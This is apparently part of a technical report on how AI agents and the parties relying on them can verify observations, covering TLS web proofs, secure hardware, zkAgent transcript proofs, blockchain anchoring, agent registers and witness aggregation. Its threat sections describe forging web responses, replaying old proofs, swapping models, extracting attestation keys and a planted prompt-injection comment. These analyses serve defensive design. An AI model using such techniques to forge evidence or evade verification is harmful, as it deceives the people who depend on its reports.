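A dishonest prover can mislead by choosing which passages to reveal. If the supplier's page lists batch 4417 as recalled and batch 4471 as safe, the carrier could reveal the word "recalled" from the first entry beside the number 4471 from the second. Zhang and colleagues identified this kind of quoting out of context in the DECO paper. They have the prover show where the passage appears in the page's structure, as well as that it appears at all. This works because most web data come in formats that software can parse, such as HTML.

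TLSNotary still supports only TLS 1.2, which most websites accept. The project is run by PSE, an Ethereum Foundation team, whose May 2026 roadmap listed work on TLS 1.3 as paused and a first production version as planned for the second half of the year.

### Forwarding the encrypted traffic

Multi-party computation is slow, and a second approach avoids most of it by using the verifier as a proxy. The warehouse's software opens the connection to the supplier's site and forwards encrypted traffic between the site and the carrier's software. It keeps a copy of that traffic but cannot decrypt it. The carrier now holds the whole session key, but it cannot replace a record that the warehouse has already stored.

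The carrier still has to show that it is decrypting the stored traffic with the right key, and TLSNotary's *Introducing Proxy Mode* (2026) explains how. TLS derives all of a session's keys from one master secret, and each side ends the handshake with a "Finished" message that depends on this secret and on everything exchanged so far. The carrier proves in zero knowledge that its secret produces keys that correctly open the Finished messages in the warehouse's copy. The warehouse's software then checks the tags on the site's later records, which ties the page to the same handshake.

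Luo, Jia and colleagues, in *Proxying Is Enough*, examined whether the prover could skip the proof about the master secret and hand over the key for the response instead. In general this is unsafe, because the common TLS encryption schemes let someone who knows the key construct one encrypted message that decrypts to two different texts under two different keys. In their example, a bank customer arranges for the bank to send a record that shows a balance of 10 under the real key, then uses another key to "prove" a balance of 1,000. The shortcut is safe for ordinary web pages because web responses begin with headers in a set format, and the chance that both texts fit it is negligible. Luo and colleagues found that the shortcut cuts running time by 60–90% in common cases.

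Unlike splitting the key, the proxy approach assumes that the verifier is really connected to the supplier's site and that nobody tampers with the traffic between them. If the carrier controlled that part of the network, perhaps by redirecting internet routes, it could use its session key to insert a false page with valid tags before the warehouse's software recorded anything. Sites may also block the verifier, because it is likely to run in a data centre and many sites block visitors with data-centre addresses.

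Neither approach suits every intermediary. Some agents reach their tools and models through a routing service that assembles the request from several parts. *TrustedARI* (2026) argues that existing designs would either let the routing service read the plain text or require computationally intensive proofs over the whole exchange, and proposes a protocol for this arrangement.

### Fetching the page in secure hardware

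A trusted execution environment is a protected area of a processor that can prove to others which program it is running. Town Crier, a system from 2016, uses one to fetch web pages. Applied to the recall notice, the method has four steps:

1. A fetching program starts in the protected area. The processor records the program's hash and keeps other software on the machine, including the operating system, out of its memory.
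2. The program generates a signing key. The processor issues an attestation that ties the public half of this key to the program's hash, and a certificate from the chip maker backs the attestation.
3. The program logs in to the supplier's site over TLS, reads the notice and signs it.
4. The warehouse's software checks the chip maker's certificate, the program's hash and the signature on the notice.

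If the hash belongs to a published program that copies pages faithfully, the warehouse doesn't need to trust whoever owns the machine. This method also avoids the heavy cryptography of the other two. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* considers secure hardware the most practical option for computation on the scale of AI. The survey also objects to the industry selling such services as "zkTLS", since they contain no zero-knowledge proofs.

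However, the program handles the carrier's password and the page in plain text, so both can leak if the protection fails. *VET Your Agent* (2025), which applies web proofs to the calls an agent makes to models and tools, therefore recommends secure hardware for public or less sensitive data and split keys for secrets. Its demonstration is a trading agent that fetches public market prices through secure hardware. The agent's calls to the language model carry an access key and possibly private instructions, so they go through a split-key session.

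### Running times and data costs

TLSNotary's *Proxy mode benchmarks* (2026) compares the project's two modes on simulated networks, using a 1 KB request and a 2 KB response. The times below are averages of ten runs of the desktop version.

| Connection | Split key | Proxy |
|---|---|---|
| Cable | 14.5 s | 1.6 s |
| Mobile 5G | 10.4 s | 1.6 s |
| Fibre | 3.6 s | 1.0 s |

In a browser, the split-key sessions took 4.8 to 15.5 seconds and the proxy sessions took 1.4 to 2.0 seconds. Most of the difference comes from the roughly 30 MB of data that the prover must upload before a split-key session can begin. This upload alone takes about 52 seconds at 5 Mbit/s and about one second at 1 Gbit/s. Distance also slows split-key sessions, because their handshake needs around 40 exchanges between prover and verifier.

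Longer pages cost comparatively little. TLSNotary's *Frequently Asked Questions* gives a forecast for the protocol after an upgrade planned for 2025, which amounts to

$U \approx 25 + 10q + 0.04p$

where $U$ is the prover's upload in megabytes, $q$ the size of the request and $p$ the size of the response, both in kilobytes. A 1 KB request for a 100 KB page would need about 39 MB. The fixed part dominates, so one request for a long page is much cheaper than many requests for short ones. In the tests for TLSNotary's *alpha.14 Performance Improvements* (2026), a split-key session with a 10 KB response took about 5 seconds on the desktop and 10 seconds in a browser, over a 100 Mbit/s connection.

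*VET Your Agent* measured these delays from the agent's side, using cloud machines with very fast connections to the verifier. A short call to Claude Haiku 4.5 took 1.80 seconds when made directly, 1.97 seconds when routed through secure hardware, and 2.46 seconds in a split-key session. The split-key time grew to 6.61 seconds by the 32nd message of a conversation, because each request repeats the whole conversation so far. Summarising older messages would limit this growth.

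Even 15 seconds is negligible for one recall notice. But an agent that reads 200 pages for a single task over a cable connection, proving them one at a time with split keys, would spend about 48 minutes on proofs and upload about 6 GB. It would have to reserve proofs for the few pages that justify an expensive or irreversible action.

### Who has to trust the witness

In both TLSNotary modes, the verifier has to take part while the session is running, so it could work with the prover to fabricate the whole session. This is why TLSNotary insisted in June 2026 that its proofs convince only those who trust the verifier. The warehouse has very strong evidence because it knows that its own software did not help fabricate the session. The insurer does not know this and may suspect that the warehouse and the carrier invented the recall together.

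To convince the insurer, the carrier would use a notary, a verifier run by a third party. After the session, the notary signs an attestation that it took part in a genuine session with the supplier's site, together with commitments to what the two sides exchanged. Anyone can check the notary's signature a year later, but they must trust that the notary was honest. In the split-key mode, the notary does not see the page or learn which site the carrier visited. The carrier later reveals both to whoever checks the attestation.

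The insurer could reduce this trust by requiring attestations from three out of five independent notaries, so that a dishonest carrier would have to corrupt three of them. Each attestation would need its own session. *Deploying TLS Oracles Using Interactive ZK* (Xie, 2025) recommends running the verifier in a trusted execution environment to make collusion harder. *VET Your Agent* tested this combination and found that it added little time, with a 32-message conversation taking 152 seconds instead of 136. This setup also protects secrets better than fetching the page in secure hardware, because the notary never has the plain text.

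Some proposals appear to do without a witness. *Binding Agent ID* (2025) describes an agent that records its own TLS session, then proves in zero knowledge that the handshake was valid and that certain data were in the response. TLSNotary's argument applies to this design. If the agent's operator holds the session keys, the operator can complete a genuine handshake, write a false response with valid tags and prove that it fits the session. That proof would be mathematically correct, so a proof from this design could convince an outsider only if something kept the operator away from the keys during the session.

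Replay is a problem here too, and *VET Your Agent* states that its scheme does not guarantee freshness. A carrier could hide a recall by showing a genuine proof of last week's page, from before the supplier posted the notice. The warehouse's software should require a recent session time from a clock the carrier does not control, or act as verifier itself in a new session. Even then, the carrier chooses which pages to prove, so it can prove a page that does not mention batch 4471 and leave out one that does.

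TLSNotary's documentation states that the protocol does not solve the oracle problem, because a blockchain that receives web data through a notary has to trust that notary. A web proof, like a signature, does not show whether the content is true.

### The hardware attacks of 2025

Secure hardware replaces trust in a notary with trust in a chip, and in 2025 researchers showed that this trust depends on who has physical access to the chip. Intel (2025) acknowledged two attacks, WireTap and Battering RAM, on SGX, the older of its two technologies for trusted execution. Both required direct access to the hardware and could expose the keys that a processor uses to sign attestations.

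A third attack, TEE.fail, followed in October. According to Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025), it extended the earlier work to servers with current-generation memory, including those with Xeon 6 processors. SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys From Intel and AMD* reported that it also required physical access and could extract keys from AMD's technology as well as Intel's.

An attacker with an attestation key can certify a program that never ran in a protected area, and a receiver that checks the attestation correctly will accept it. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a review on an Ethereum research forum, reports that the TEE.fail researchers forged an attestation with nonsensical contents that passed verification at Intel's highest trust level.

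Neither AMD nor Intel treats this as a fault to repair. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says that the technology is not meant to withstand physical attacks and that the company plans no mitigation. The forum review describes Intel's position similarly and adds that Intel cannot fix the memory encryption through a processor update.

The attacks matter when the machine's owner is the one under suspicion. They do not let a stranger on the internet forge a web page. If the carrier fetched the recall notice with a server in its own office, the attestation would now be weak evidence, because the carrier would have all the access the attacks need. If the server were in a large cloud data centre, the carrier would need help from someone inside. An ordinary attestation identifies the chip and the program but not the building, so the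 warehouse can't tell from it which case applies.

*Mind the Gap*, a post on a forum run by the blockchain research group Flashbots, proposes adding this information by having the data-centre operator vouch for the machine alongside the chip maker. Intel has announced a similar endorsement of its own. Either would make the forgery harder, but the warehouse would then have to trust the data centre too.

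### Proving a whole agent transcript

A web proof covers one exchange with one site. Even with a valid proof, the carrier's agent might have misreported a genuine notice, or its operator might have swapped the advertised language model for a cheaper one. *zkAgent* (Wang, Lou and colleagues, 2026) attempts to prove the agent's entire run. It focuses on AI providers that run both the model and some of its tools on their own servers, and so could substitute the model or invent tool results without the user noticing.

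zkAgent produces one proof that a specified model generated the transcript, from the conversion of text into numbers to the choice of each output token (a word or part of a word). Each tool result comes with its own smaller proof. For a website, this is a proof of the TLS session. For a program, it is a proof that the program ran correctly.

Earlier systems proved a model's output one token at a time, which is very slow. Wang and colleagues wait until the run is over, then prove a single pass through the model over the complete transcript. That pass reproduces the calculation behind every token because each token in these models depends only on the tokens before it.

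On GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, proving a transcript of 512 tokens took 0.40 seconds per token, or about three and a half minutes in all. This was 767 times faster than the previous best system. Checking the proof took 0.42 seconds instead of more than an hour. For a real run of a coding assistant, producing the proof took 99.74 seconds and checking it took 0.28 seconds.

Proving the output of larger models has taken much more computation. The survey *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) lists a system that needed 150 seconds per token for Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. Proving is quickly getting faster. In August 2026, noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* reported early results from Attestable, a newly launched service that proved the output of a model with 31 billion parameters at 53 tokens per second on one high-end graphics processor.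 Verification took well under a second, but the launch post did not give the total proving time or the memory required.

zkAgent would still need a witness even if proofs were faster. When a tool result comes from a website, the proof includes a TLS session in which someone other than the prover must have taken part. The model provider must also cooperate, because only the provider has the model and can generate the proof. A notarised session doesn't require the provider's cooperation, so the warehouse could use one today to check which model service sent an answer, but not which model produced it.

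## What a blockchain adds to a signed observation

Suppose the cold-store agent ordered a batch destroyed in March because sensor 17 reported 12 °C, and in September the insurer asks for evidence. The warehouse produces the signed reading, but the signature doesn't show whether the agent had this reading when it gave the order or whether someone with control of the sensor made it sign the reading months later. If the sensor's certificate has since expired, the insurer also has to find out whether the key was valid in March. A shared ledger can provide evidence on both points.

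### Anchoring a batch of readings

Anchoring each reading separately would take a ledger entry every minute. A Merkle tree combines the hashes of a whole batch into one hash, so the batch needs only one entry.

The sensor sends a reading every minute, so 1,000 readings cover 16 hours and 40 minutes. The warehouse's software hashes each signed reading, which gives $h_1$ to $h_{1000}$. It then joins neighbouring hashes in pairs and hashes each pair:

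$h_{1,2} = H(h_1|h_2)$

The first round leaves 500 hashes, the second 250 and the third 125. When a round starts with an odd number, the last hash moves to the next round unpaired. After ten rounds, one hash remains, called the root, which the software writes to the ledger.

To prove later that a reading belonged to the batch, the warehouse gives the insurer the reading and the partner hash from each round. The insurer's software hashes the reading, combines the result with the first partner, hashes again, and continues upwards. If it arrives at the root on the ledger, the reading was in the batch. The proof contains at most

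$\lceil \log_2 1000 \rceil = 10$

hashes. With SHA-256, a common hash function whose output is 32 bytes long, that makes 320 bytes. A batch of a million readings would need 20 hashes, or 640 bytes, and the ledger would still store only the 32-byte root.

The ledger cannot restore a reading from its hash, so someone has to keep the originals. Hashes of predictable data can also reveal the data. A temperature between −10 and 30 °C, measured to a tenth of a degree, has only 401 possible values, and an outsider could hash each one until the result matched the hash on the ledger. Hashing a random number together with each reading prevents this.

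Anchoring protects a reading only once the root is on the ledger. If the software anchors once per batch, the first reading is unprotected for more than 16 hours, and someone who controls both the sensor and the database could replace it during that time. Smaller batches shorten the delay but need more ledger entries, for which public blockchains charge fees.

### What an anchored record proves

A root's position in the blockchain shows the latest time its readings could have been made. If the agent anchors the 12 °C reading, waits for the ledger to accept the root, and only then orders the destruction, the insurer can see that the evidence came before the order. A reading might still be older than it looks. The sensor can rule this out by including the hash of the newest block in what it signs, which sets an earliest time for the reading, as Apple's time tokens do.

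Anchoring also exposes later changes. A signature already reveals edits by anyone who lacks the key, so for signed readings the ledger mainly exposes changes by the key's holder. For unsigned observations, such as the night guard's message or most web pages, the ledger is the only one of the two safeguards available, and it covers only changes made after the agent records them. An operator can still invent a message from the guard and then anchor it.

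A source can also sign two incompatible statements. The supplier might send the warehouse a signed notice that batch 4471 is safe and the insurer a signed notice recalling it, and both signatures would be valid. If all parties accept only notices whose hashes are on the shared ledger, the supplier has to choose one notice or publish both where everyone can find the contradiction.

A blockchain holds no record of an observation that nobody anchors to it. The sensor numbers its messages, so a jump from 4,182 to 4,190 shows that seven readings are missing. A web page has no such counter, so an operator could omit an inconvenient version without leaving a gap in the numbering.

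### An agent pipeline on Hyperledger Fabric

*A Blockchain-Monitored Agentic AI Architecture for Trusted Perception–Reasoning–Action Pipelines* (Jan, Razzaqi and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that builds anchoring into an agent's working loop. The team used Hyperledger Fabric, software for running permissioned blockchains, and tested the system on three tasks with simulated services: restocking an inventory, adjusting traffic signals and responding to health-monitor alerts.

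One program collects and hashes the observations. Several language-model agents, with GPT-4o-mini as the planner, then propose an action. A supervising agent sends the proposal to a smart contract as

$Tx = (AgentID, ActionID, Params, ObsHash)$

where $Params$ holds the details of the action, such as a quantity to order, and $ObsHash$ is the hash of the observations behind it. The contract goes through three steps:

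1. It checks that $AgentID$ is on a list of approved agents, and otherwise rejects the proposal.
2. It looks up the policy for $ActionID$ and checks that $Params$ stays within the policy's limits. If not, it reports a safety violation and rejects the proposal.
3. It saves $Tx$ to the ledger and approves the action.

After approval, another program carries out the action through the Model Context Protocol and records a hash of the result.

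No step uses $ObsHash$ before the contract saves it, and the contract could not check a temperature from its hash. Suppose an attacker heats sensor 17 until it reports 12 °C, and the agent proposes to cool the room to 3 °C. The agent is on the list and 3 °C is within the permitted range, so the contract approves the action and permanently stores the hash of the misleading reading. If the agent proposed −5 °C, the contract would reject it whether or not the reading was right. The written design optionally lets the contract query outside services on risk and compliance, which could in principle examine the observation, but the published algorithm leaves this out.

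Over 50 trials, a full cycle took 1.82 seconds on average, compared with 1.42 seconds for the same agents without the blockchain. The language model's reasoning took 0.9 to 1.2 seconds of the cycle and the blockchain check 0.35 to 0.45 seconds. Throughput fell from about 55 to about 45 transactions per second. Increasing the number of parallel agents from 5 to 50 lengthened response times by 11–18%, and beyond 50 agents, proposals began to queue.

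The contract also blocked 14 unsafe or unreasonable actions that the system without a blockchain carried out. That system had no policy check at all, so the difference shows the value of having limits. An ordinary program with the same list and limits would have blocked the same 14 actions. Jan and colleagues, however, take the result as proof that blockchain validation can prevent harmful actions that nobody is monitoring.

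None of the reported tests gave the agents a forged or altered observation, so the blocked actions are not evidence of how the system handles false inputs. Jan and colleagues confirmed that the hashes on the ledger matched the raw inputs, so the anchoring worked. In a real deployment, the blockchain's distinct contribution would be to stop the warehouse from quietly loosening the limits or rewriting the log, provided that other organisations ran some of the computers. In the test network, three computers kept the ledger and a single service decided the order of transactions.

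### A shared register of keys and revocations

Receivers also need to agree on which keys are valid. If the supplier, the carrier and the warehouse each keep their own list, one may still accept a key that another has withdrawn. A register on a shared ledger gives them all the same list.

*BlockA2A* (Zou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) proposes such a register for agents that exchange messages. Each agent creates a key pair and writes a document containing its public key, network address, abilities and permissions. The document stays off the blockchain. A smart contract records the agent's identifier, the document's hash, the registration time and a flag that shows whether the identity has been revoked.

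When the carrier's agent sends a signed message, the warehouse's agent takes four steps:

1. It looks up the carrier's identifier in the contract and gets the document's hash and the revocation flag.
2. It fetches the document from IPFS, a file-sharing network that finds files by their hashes, and checks that the document matches the hash in the contract.
3. It checks the message's signature with the public key in the document.
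4. It checks that the document permits the request.

An attacker who swaps a different key into the document changes its hash, so the second step fails. Revocation takes one change to the flag, which everyone who checks afterwards can see. But the receiver still has to check, and if the register does not respond, the agent must choose between accepting and refusing, just as it would if a revocation list were unreachable.

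BlockA2A also anchors the data that agents exchange by recording each file's hash, its IPFS address and the time. For data from a website, it uses a split-key session like DECO's, and then an oracle, a service that brings outside facts onto a blockchain, signs the hash. When agents finish a stage of a joint task, each one signs, and software merges the signatures into one of constant size for the contract to verify. The contract also gets the agents' public keys for this check through an oracle, so a check on the blockchain can depend on a service outside it.

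Zou and colleagues measured these average times on their prototype:

| Operation | Time |
|---|---|
| Register a document's hash | 27.9 ms |
| Sign a message | 0.2 ms |
| Fetch the sender's document | 2.3 ms |
| Verify the signature | 13.0 ms |
| Anchor a piece of data | 34.9 ms |
| Record a completed stage | 64.0 ms |
| Stop a task after tampering | 87.0 ms |
| Revoke an agent's permissions | 91.8 ms |
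| Flag a suspicious agent | 135.0 ms |

These figures cover computation only. The whole system, including the blockchain, ran on one server, and the researchers deliberately left out network delays. On many public blockchains, an entry also has to wait for the next block, usually seconds and sometimes minutes, according to *Blockchain Technology Overview* (2019).

The evidence that BlockA2A stops attacks is weaker than the evidence on its speed. The abstract mentions empirical evaluations, but the security evaluation is a table matching ten kinds of attack with the component meant to counter each, and the researchers don't report attacking the running system. Against prompt injection, for example, the software compares the hash of an incoming prompt with the hash on the ledger and stops the task if they differ. This would catch a prompt changed in transit but miss a hostile customer comment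 that was already on the supplier's page when the agent recorded its hash on the ledger, because the two hashes would match.

A register entry also needs backing from outside the register. If the register is open to all, anyone could enter a new agent under the supplier's name. *AIP* (2026), which proposes a different identity scheme for agents, points out that a self-made identifier proves control of a key but gives no reason to trust whoever controls it. The verifier then needs an authority to vouch for the owner, which brings back the central trust that the register was supposed to remove. Even a trusted entry may be out of date. *OpenAgenet* (2026), an infrastructure design for networks of agents, requires an outside system that has read an agent's entry to verify the entry's version, the evidence that it was properly published and the agent's network address before calling the agent.

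Public registers for agents are at an early stage. ERC-8004, a proposed standard for the Ethereum blockchain, defines registers for agents' identities, their reputations and checks on their work. The survey *Toward Web 4.0* found that only 2 of 13 Ethereum standards specifically for AI agents were final, although developers already use many drafts. Other designs don't use a blockchain. According to *AI Agents with Decentralized Identifiers and Verifiable Credentials* (2025), the Agent Network Protocol keeps its identifiers on centrally managed web servers, which the paper calls pragmatic but less decentralised.

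### An oracle whose key the blockchain checks

In BlockA2A, the receiving agent has to consult the register. *Internalising the Identity Primitive* (Suzuki, 2026) describes a system that makes this check part of the blockchain program, which rejects any step whose input lacks a valid signature from a registered oracle. Unlike the contract on Hyperledger Fabric, this program therefore checks who signed the observation.

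Suzuki's agent is a tiny neural network with 416 weights, all derived from the agent's private key. Suzuki's main aim is to give an agent an identity that nobody can transfer to a different neural network, and the oracle is an extension. The agent runs on an ordinary computer and submits a proof of each step to devnet, the public test version of the Solana blockchain. When the operator registers the agent, the register also stores the public key of the oracle that will supply the agent's inputs.

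At step $t$ the oracle signs the input $x_t$, which consists of five numbers. In simplified form,

$\sigma_t = \mathrm{Sign}(k_o, t|H(y_{t-1})|x_t)$

where $k_o$ is the oracle's private key and $y_{t-1}$ is the agent's previous output. The agent's computer then produces a zero-knowledge proof that this signature is valid and that the network calculated its next state from $x_t$. The proof reveals the oracle's public key and the step number. The program on Solana verifies the proof, checks that the key is the registered one and that $t$ is the next step in sequence, and checks the agent's own signature. The step number prevents anyone from reusing an old input.

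An earlier version shows why the register matters. Its proof also established that someone had signed the input, but the blockchain never checked whose key it was, so the operator could make up an input and sign it with a new key.

The agent completed 168 steps in a row without a rejection. The program charged it 10,000 lamports (Solana's smallest unit of currency) per step, so its balance fell from 12,000,000 to 10,320,000, just above the 10,000,000 at which it would have had to stop. In separate tests, the program rejected a proof based on an unregistered oracle's signature. It also rejected a valid proof signed with the wrong agent key, and accepted the same proof when signed with the right key. Suzuki did not test on the blockchain whether the program rejects an input from an earlier step.

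Each proof took about 53 seconds on one graphics card. Suzuki concedes that for such a small network, publishing the weights and letting others repeat the calculation would take fewer resources.

The limits Suzuki lists are severe for anyone who wants to verify perception. The operator held the oracle's key. The program requires the oracle and the agent to have different keys, but one person can hold both. The inputs were artificial and did not come from a sensor. Suzuki states that the check proves the registered oracle signed the input, not that the input is true or harmless. Using several oracles that risk a financial penalty for lying would not fully solve this, because if they all sign the same falsehood, the blockchain has no true value to compare it with.

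The register has no way to replace an oracle's key, so after a theft the operator would have to abandon the agent's identity and start again. A stranger can also copy the agent's registration proof and submit it with a different oracle key before the owner does, which would keep the owner from registering the agent but would not give the stranger control of it. Devnet deletes old transactions and its operator may reset it, so the experiment's lasting record is a set of log files in a public archive.

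### Whether a database or a public log would do

Most of the checks in these three systems do not need a blockchain. An ordinary server can keep a list of keys, enforce limits on actions and store hashes. Zou, Guo and colleagues (2026) dropped the blockchain in *InterSAGE*, their follow-up to BlockA2A, citing transaction delays, transaction fees and the need for all participants to share one ledger.

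In InterSAGE, each agent keeps its own record as a chain of hashes, linked like the blocks of a blockchain, and signs the entries with a key that the core of the operating system protects. The design is still a framework without performance measurements. Its main weakness as evidence is that an operator who gets past that protection could keep two validly signed chains and show one to the supplier and the other to the insurer.

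The simplest alternative to a blockchain is a signed database. The warehouse or an outside company stores the entries, signs each one and gives the other parties copies of the signatures. *A Decision Framework for Blockchain Adoption* (2022) recommends a database whenever a single organisation can manage the data. It describes ImmuDB, a database that guards against accidental changes, as more efficient than a blockchain. It also describes fully private blockchains as technically poor, though good for marketing.

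A transparency log is a middle ground between a database and a blockchain. One organisation runs it, but anyone can check it. The operator adds entries to a Merkle tree that only grows, and regularly publishes a signed root. A reader can ask for proof that an entry is in the tree, the same kind of proof used for the sensor readings, or for proof that today's tree contains all of yesterday's entries in the same order. A reader who kept yesterday's root would therefore notice if the operator had changed or removed an old entry.

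The operator could still show the supplier one tree and the insurer another. They would find out when they compared roots, and two conflicting roots with the operator's signature would prove the fraud to anyone. Independent witnesses can make this comparison routine by signing each new root only if its tree extends the last one they saw. Chrome and Safari already require signed receipts from public logs of this kind for most website certificates, so that a domain's owner can discover a certificate that an authority issued to an impostor.

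Karl Wüst and Arthur Gervais published a widely used procedure for deciding whether a blockchain is worthwhile, which *A Primer for Blockchain* (2019) sets out. Applied to the cold store, it runs as follows:

1. Does anyone need to store data? Yes: hashes of readings, recall notices, keys and revocations.
2. Is there more than one writer? If only the warehouse writes, a regular database is faster and a blockchain adds no guarantee. If the supplier and the carrier also write, continue.
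3. Is there a third party that everyone trusts and that is always online? If the insurer or an auditor would do, it can run the database for everyone.
4. Are all the writers known? For the cold store they are, which rules out an open blockchain like Bitcoin's. An open market in which unknown agents come and go would need one.
5. Do the writers trust one another? If they do, a shared database is enough. If not, a permissioned blockchain makes sense.
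6. Does the public need to check the record? The answer decides who may read the blockchain, for instance whether hospitals that receive the vaccines can.

The second question leads to a decision too early when outsiders will rely on the evidence. The warehouse may be the only writer of its temperature log, but the insurer may still suspect it of rewriting the log. A plain database does not remove that suspicion, and a blockchain would be excessive. A transparency log fits this case well, but the procedure does not include that option.

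*SoK* (2019), a review of blockchain's possible uses, starts instead with whether a system's governance and operation have to be shared. A blockchain is probably unnecessary if neither does, and probably a good fit if both do. If only one does, the review treats a blockchain as justified when participants need both to audit where data came from and to be protected against malicious deletion. This test can favor a blockchain even for the warehouse's own log, although a transparency log with a few independent copies would meet both needs.

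The three options differ mainly in what a dishonest operator can do:

| | Signed database | Transparency log | Permissioned blockchain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run by | One organisation | One organisation, with outside witnesses | Several organisations |
| Rewriting an old entry | Visible to readers who kept signed copies | Visible to anyone who kept an earlier root | Requires several members to collude |
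| Showing two histories | Visible if readers compare entries | Visible if readers or witnesses compare roots | Requires several members to collude |
| Refusing a new entry | Possible | Possible | Requires several members to collude |
| Paying out under agreed rules | Depends on the operator | Not available | Possible through a smart contract |

A signed database suits an agent whose observations matter only within one company, or within a group of companies that already trust the same auditor. It is also the fastest of the three. *Augmenting Zero Trust Architecture to Endpoints Using Blockchain* (2021), which reproduces Wüst and Gervais's comparison, concludes that a central database has higher throughput and lower delay. A database also allows corrections and deletions, which matter if observations contain personal data. On a blockchain, participants can only create and read entries, according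 to *Blockchain Technology Overview*.

A transparency log suits records that outsiders may want to check later, such as temperature logs, recall notices and published lists of sensor keys. It lets people detect tampering but does not prevent it, which is enough when the parties can go to court or cancel a contract afterwards. When an agent acts within seconds and cannot undo the action, the fraud may be discovered too late for the log to help.

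The case for a permissioned blockchain is strongest when several organisations must agree on the current state of something and none accepts another as administrator. One example is a register of revocations. If the carrier ran it, the carrier could delay revoking its own faulty tracker until a shipment had arrived. Another example is releasing the carrier's fee after a properly cooled journey. Zhu and colleagues similarly argue that the main value of blockchains lies in turning selected items, such as identities, permissions and provenance records, into states that different organisations can all verify. They say researchers should ask which trust problems need this.

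This protection depends on how many members there are and how independent they are. Under the usual procedures for reaching agreement among members that may lie, a network needs $3f+1$ members to withstand $f$ dishonest ones. A network of the warehouse, supplier, carrier and insurer can therefore withstand one dishonest member. If the warehouse and the carrier colluded, they could halt the ledger or show the other two conflicting versions of it. For a group this small, a transparency log with the other parties as witnesses may offer nearly as much protection at a lower cost.

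### Reading the ledger through a provider

An agent that consults a blockchain rarely keeps its own copy. Its software usually sends a query over the web to a company that runs one of the blockchain's computers. *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (Algithami, 2026) contrasts web services, whose data one operator controls, with blockchains, whose state anyone can verify. An agent does not benefit from this difference if it accepts the company's answer without checking it.

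If someone steals sensor 17's key and the warehouse revokes it, a hacked or dishonest provider can keep telling the agent that the key is valid. That answer is also an observation, and the agent's secure connection confirms which provider sent it but not whether it matches the ledger.

Suzuki finds that a provider that supplies out-of-date information can cause delay but no false step. The program on Solana reads the blockchain's real state when it runs, so it rejects a step based on old information, and the agent has to prepare a new one. The cold-store agent has no such safeguard, because it adjusts the cooling and destroys batches outside the blockchain, where no program repeats the lookup.

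The warehouse could run its own copy of the ledger. It would probably do so anyway as a member of a permissioned blockchain, which gives that type an advantage over a public blockchain here. Otherwise, its software can request proof from the provider. Each Ethereum block contains the root of a tree that covers the blockchain's entire current state, including the revocation flags in a register. The provider can send the flag for sensor 17 with the partner hashes that lead to this root. The agent's software then only has to check that the block is genuine, using the signatures of the computers that approved it. On a four-member permissioned blockchain, it could hold the members' public keys and require three of their signatures.

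The block must also be recent, because a genuine block from before the theft will correctly show the key as valid. But on some blockchains a competing block can still replace a very new one, so Suzuki advises reading only from blocks that the network has declared final. When checking the sensor's key, the agent's software could accept the newest final block if it is no more than a few minutes old, and otherwise act as if it had received no answer.

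Asking several providers is easier than checking proofs but gives weaker protection, because the providers may all rely on the same data centre or software. With either method, the warehouse should run the lookup outside the language model, as with the signature checks. Jan and colleagues instead gave their agents access to the blockchain as a tool, with functions for logging an observation and checking the status of an action. The results of such calls normally reach the model as text.

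## Comparing witnesses to judge whether an observation is true

If sensor 17 reports 12 °C, a valid signature and a hash on the ledger don't show whether the room is actually at 12 °C. The agent has to compare the report with other evidence to estimate whether the reading is true.

### The oracle problem

The oracle problem arises because the computers of a blockchain reach agreement by repeating the same calculation, and they cannot repeat a past measurement, such as the temperature in a warehouse on a given day. Such facts have to come from an oracle, which brings back the need for trust, as Pacheco, Zhao and colleagues (2025) point out in *Swarm Oracle*.

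Asking several oracles removes the need to trust a single reporter, but it still requires assumptions about the group, chiefly that enough of its members are honest and that they do not all depend on the same source.

### Taking the median

Suppose three thermometers in the cold store report 4.8, 5.1 and 12 °C. The false reading of 12 °C pulls the mean up to 7.3 °C. The median, the middle value when sorted, is 5.1 °C. If the faulty thermometer reported 1,000 °C instead, the mean would rise to about 337 °C, but the median would stay at 5.1 °C.

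In general, with $2f+1$ reports, $f$ liars cannot push the median outside the range of the honest reports. Exactly $f$ reports come before the median in sorted order, so the median cannot be higher than all of the honest reports, of which there are at least $f+1$. By the same argument, it cannot be lower than all of them. Three thermometers are therefore enough to tolerate one liar, and five are enough to tolerate two.

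Lying witnesses can also stay silent, so an agent that waits for reports from all $2f+1$ witnesses may wait forever. With $3f+1$ witnesses, it can proceed once it has $2f+1$ reports, because at most $f$ witnesses are silent and at most $f$ of the reports received are false. A permissioned blockchain has the same $3f+1$ requirement.

The median is only guaranteed to fall within the range of the honest reports, which may be wide. If one honest thermometer reads 3 °C beside the cooling unit and another reads 9 °C by the door, a single false report can set the median anywhere between them. A false report of 5 °C would make the room look safe while the vaccines by the door were too warm. For a yes-or-no question, such as whether the supplier has recalled a batch, taking the median amounts to a majority vote.

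### Weighing reports by their reliability

The median treats every witness alike. Bayesian scoring gives more weight to witnesses that are usually right. It starts from the odds that a statement is true before any reports arrive, then multiplies them by one factor for each witness that confirms it:

$\text{odds after} = \text{odds before} \times \frac{r_1}{1-r_1} \times \frac{r_2}{1-r_2} \times \dots$

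Here $r_i$ is the probability that witness $i$ reports correctly, whether the statement is true or false. A witness that contradicts the statement divides the odds by its factor.

Suppose the agent thinks it equally likely that the room is above 8 °C or below it, and three independent witnesses, each right 90% of the time, report that it is above. Each report multiplies the odds by 0.9/0.1, or 9:

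$1 \times 9 \times 9 \times 9 = 729$

When all three witnesses agree, the odds are 729 to 1, a probability of about 99.9%. If one disagrees, the odds are only 9 to 1. A single witness that is right 99% of the time has a factor of 99, so it outweighs two witnesses that are each right 90% of the time, whose combined factor is 81.

Researchers have proposed comparing witnesses to check messages between vehicles, where a signature shows only that the sender is enrolled. A car that receives several warnings of an accident ahead can combine them into one probability that the accident is real, giving more weight to senders that were close to the spot. It can then rate each sender by whether its warning matched the result.

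The starting odds matter as much as the reports. If the cooling almost never fails and the odds against a warm room start at 1,000 to 1, three confirming reports raise the odds of a warm room to only 729 to 1,000, a probability of about 42%. An agent that always starts from even odds will overreact to reports of rare events.

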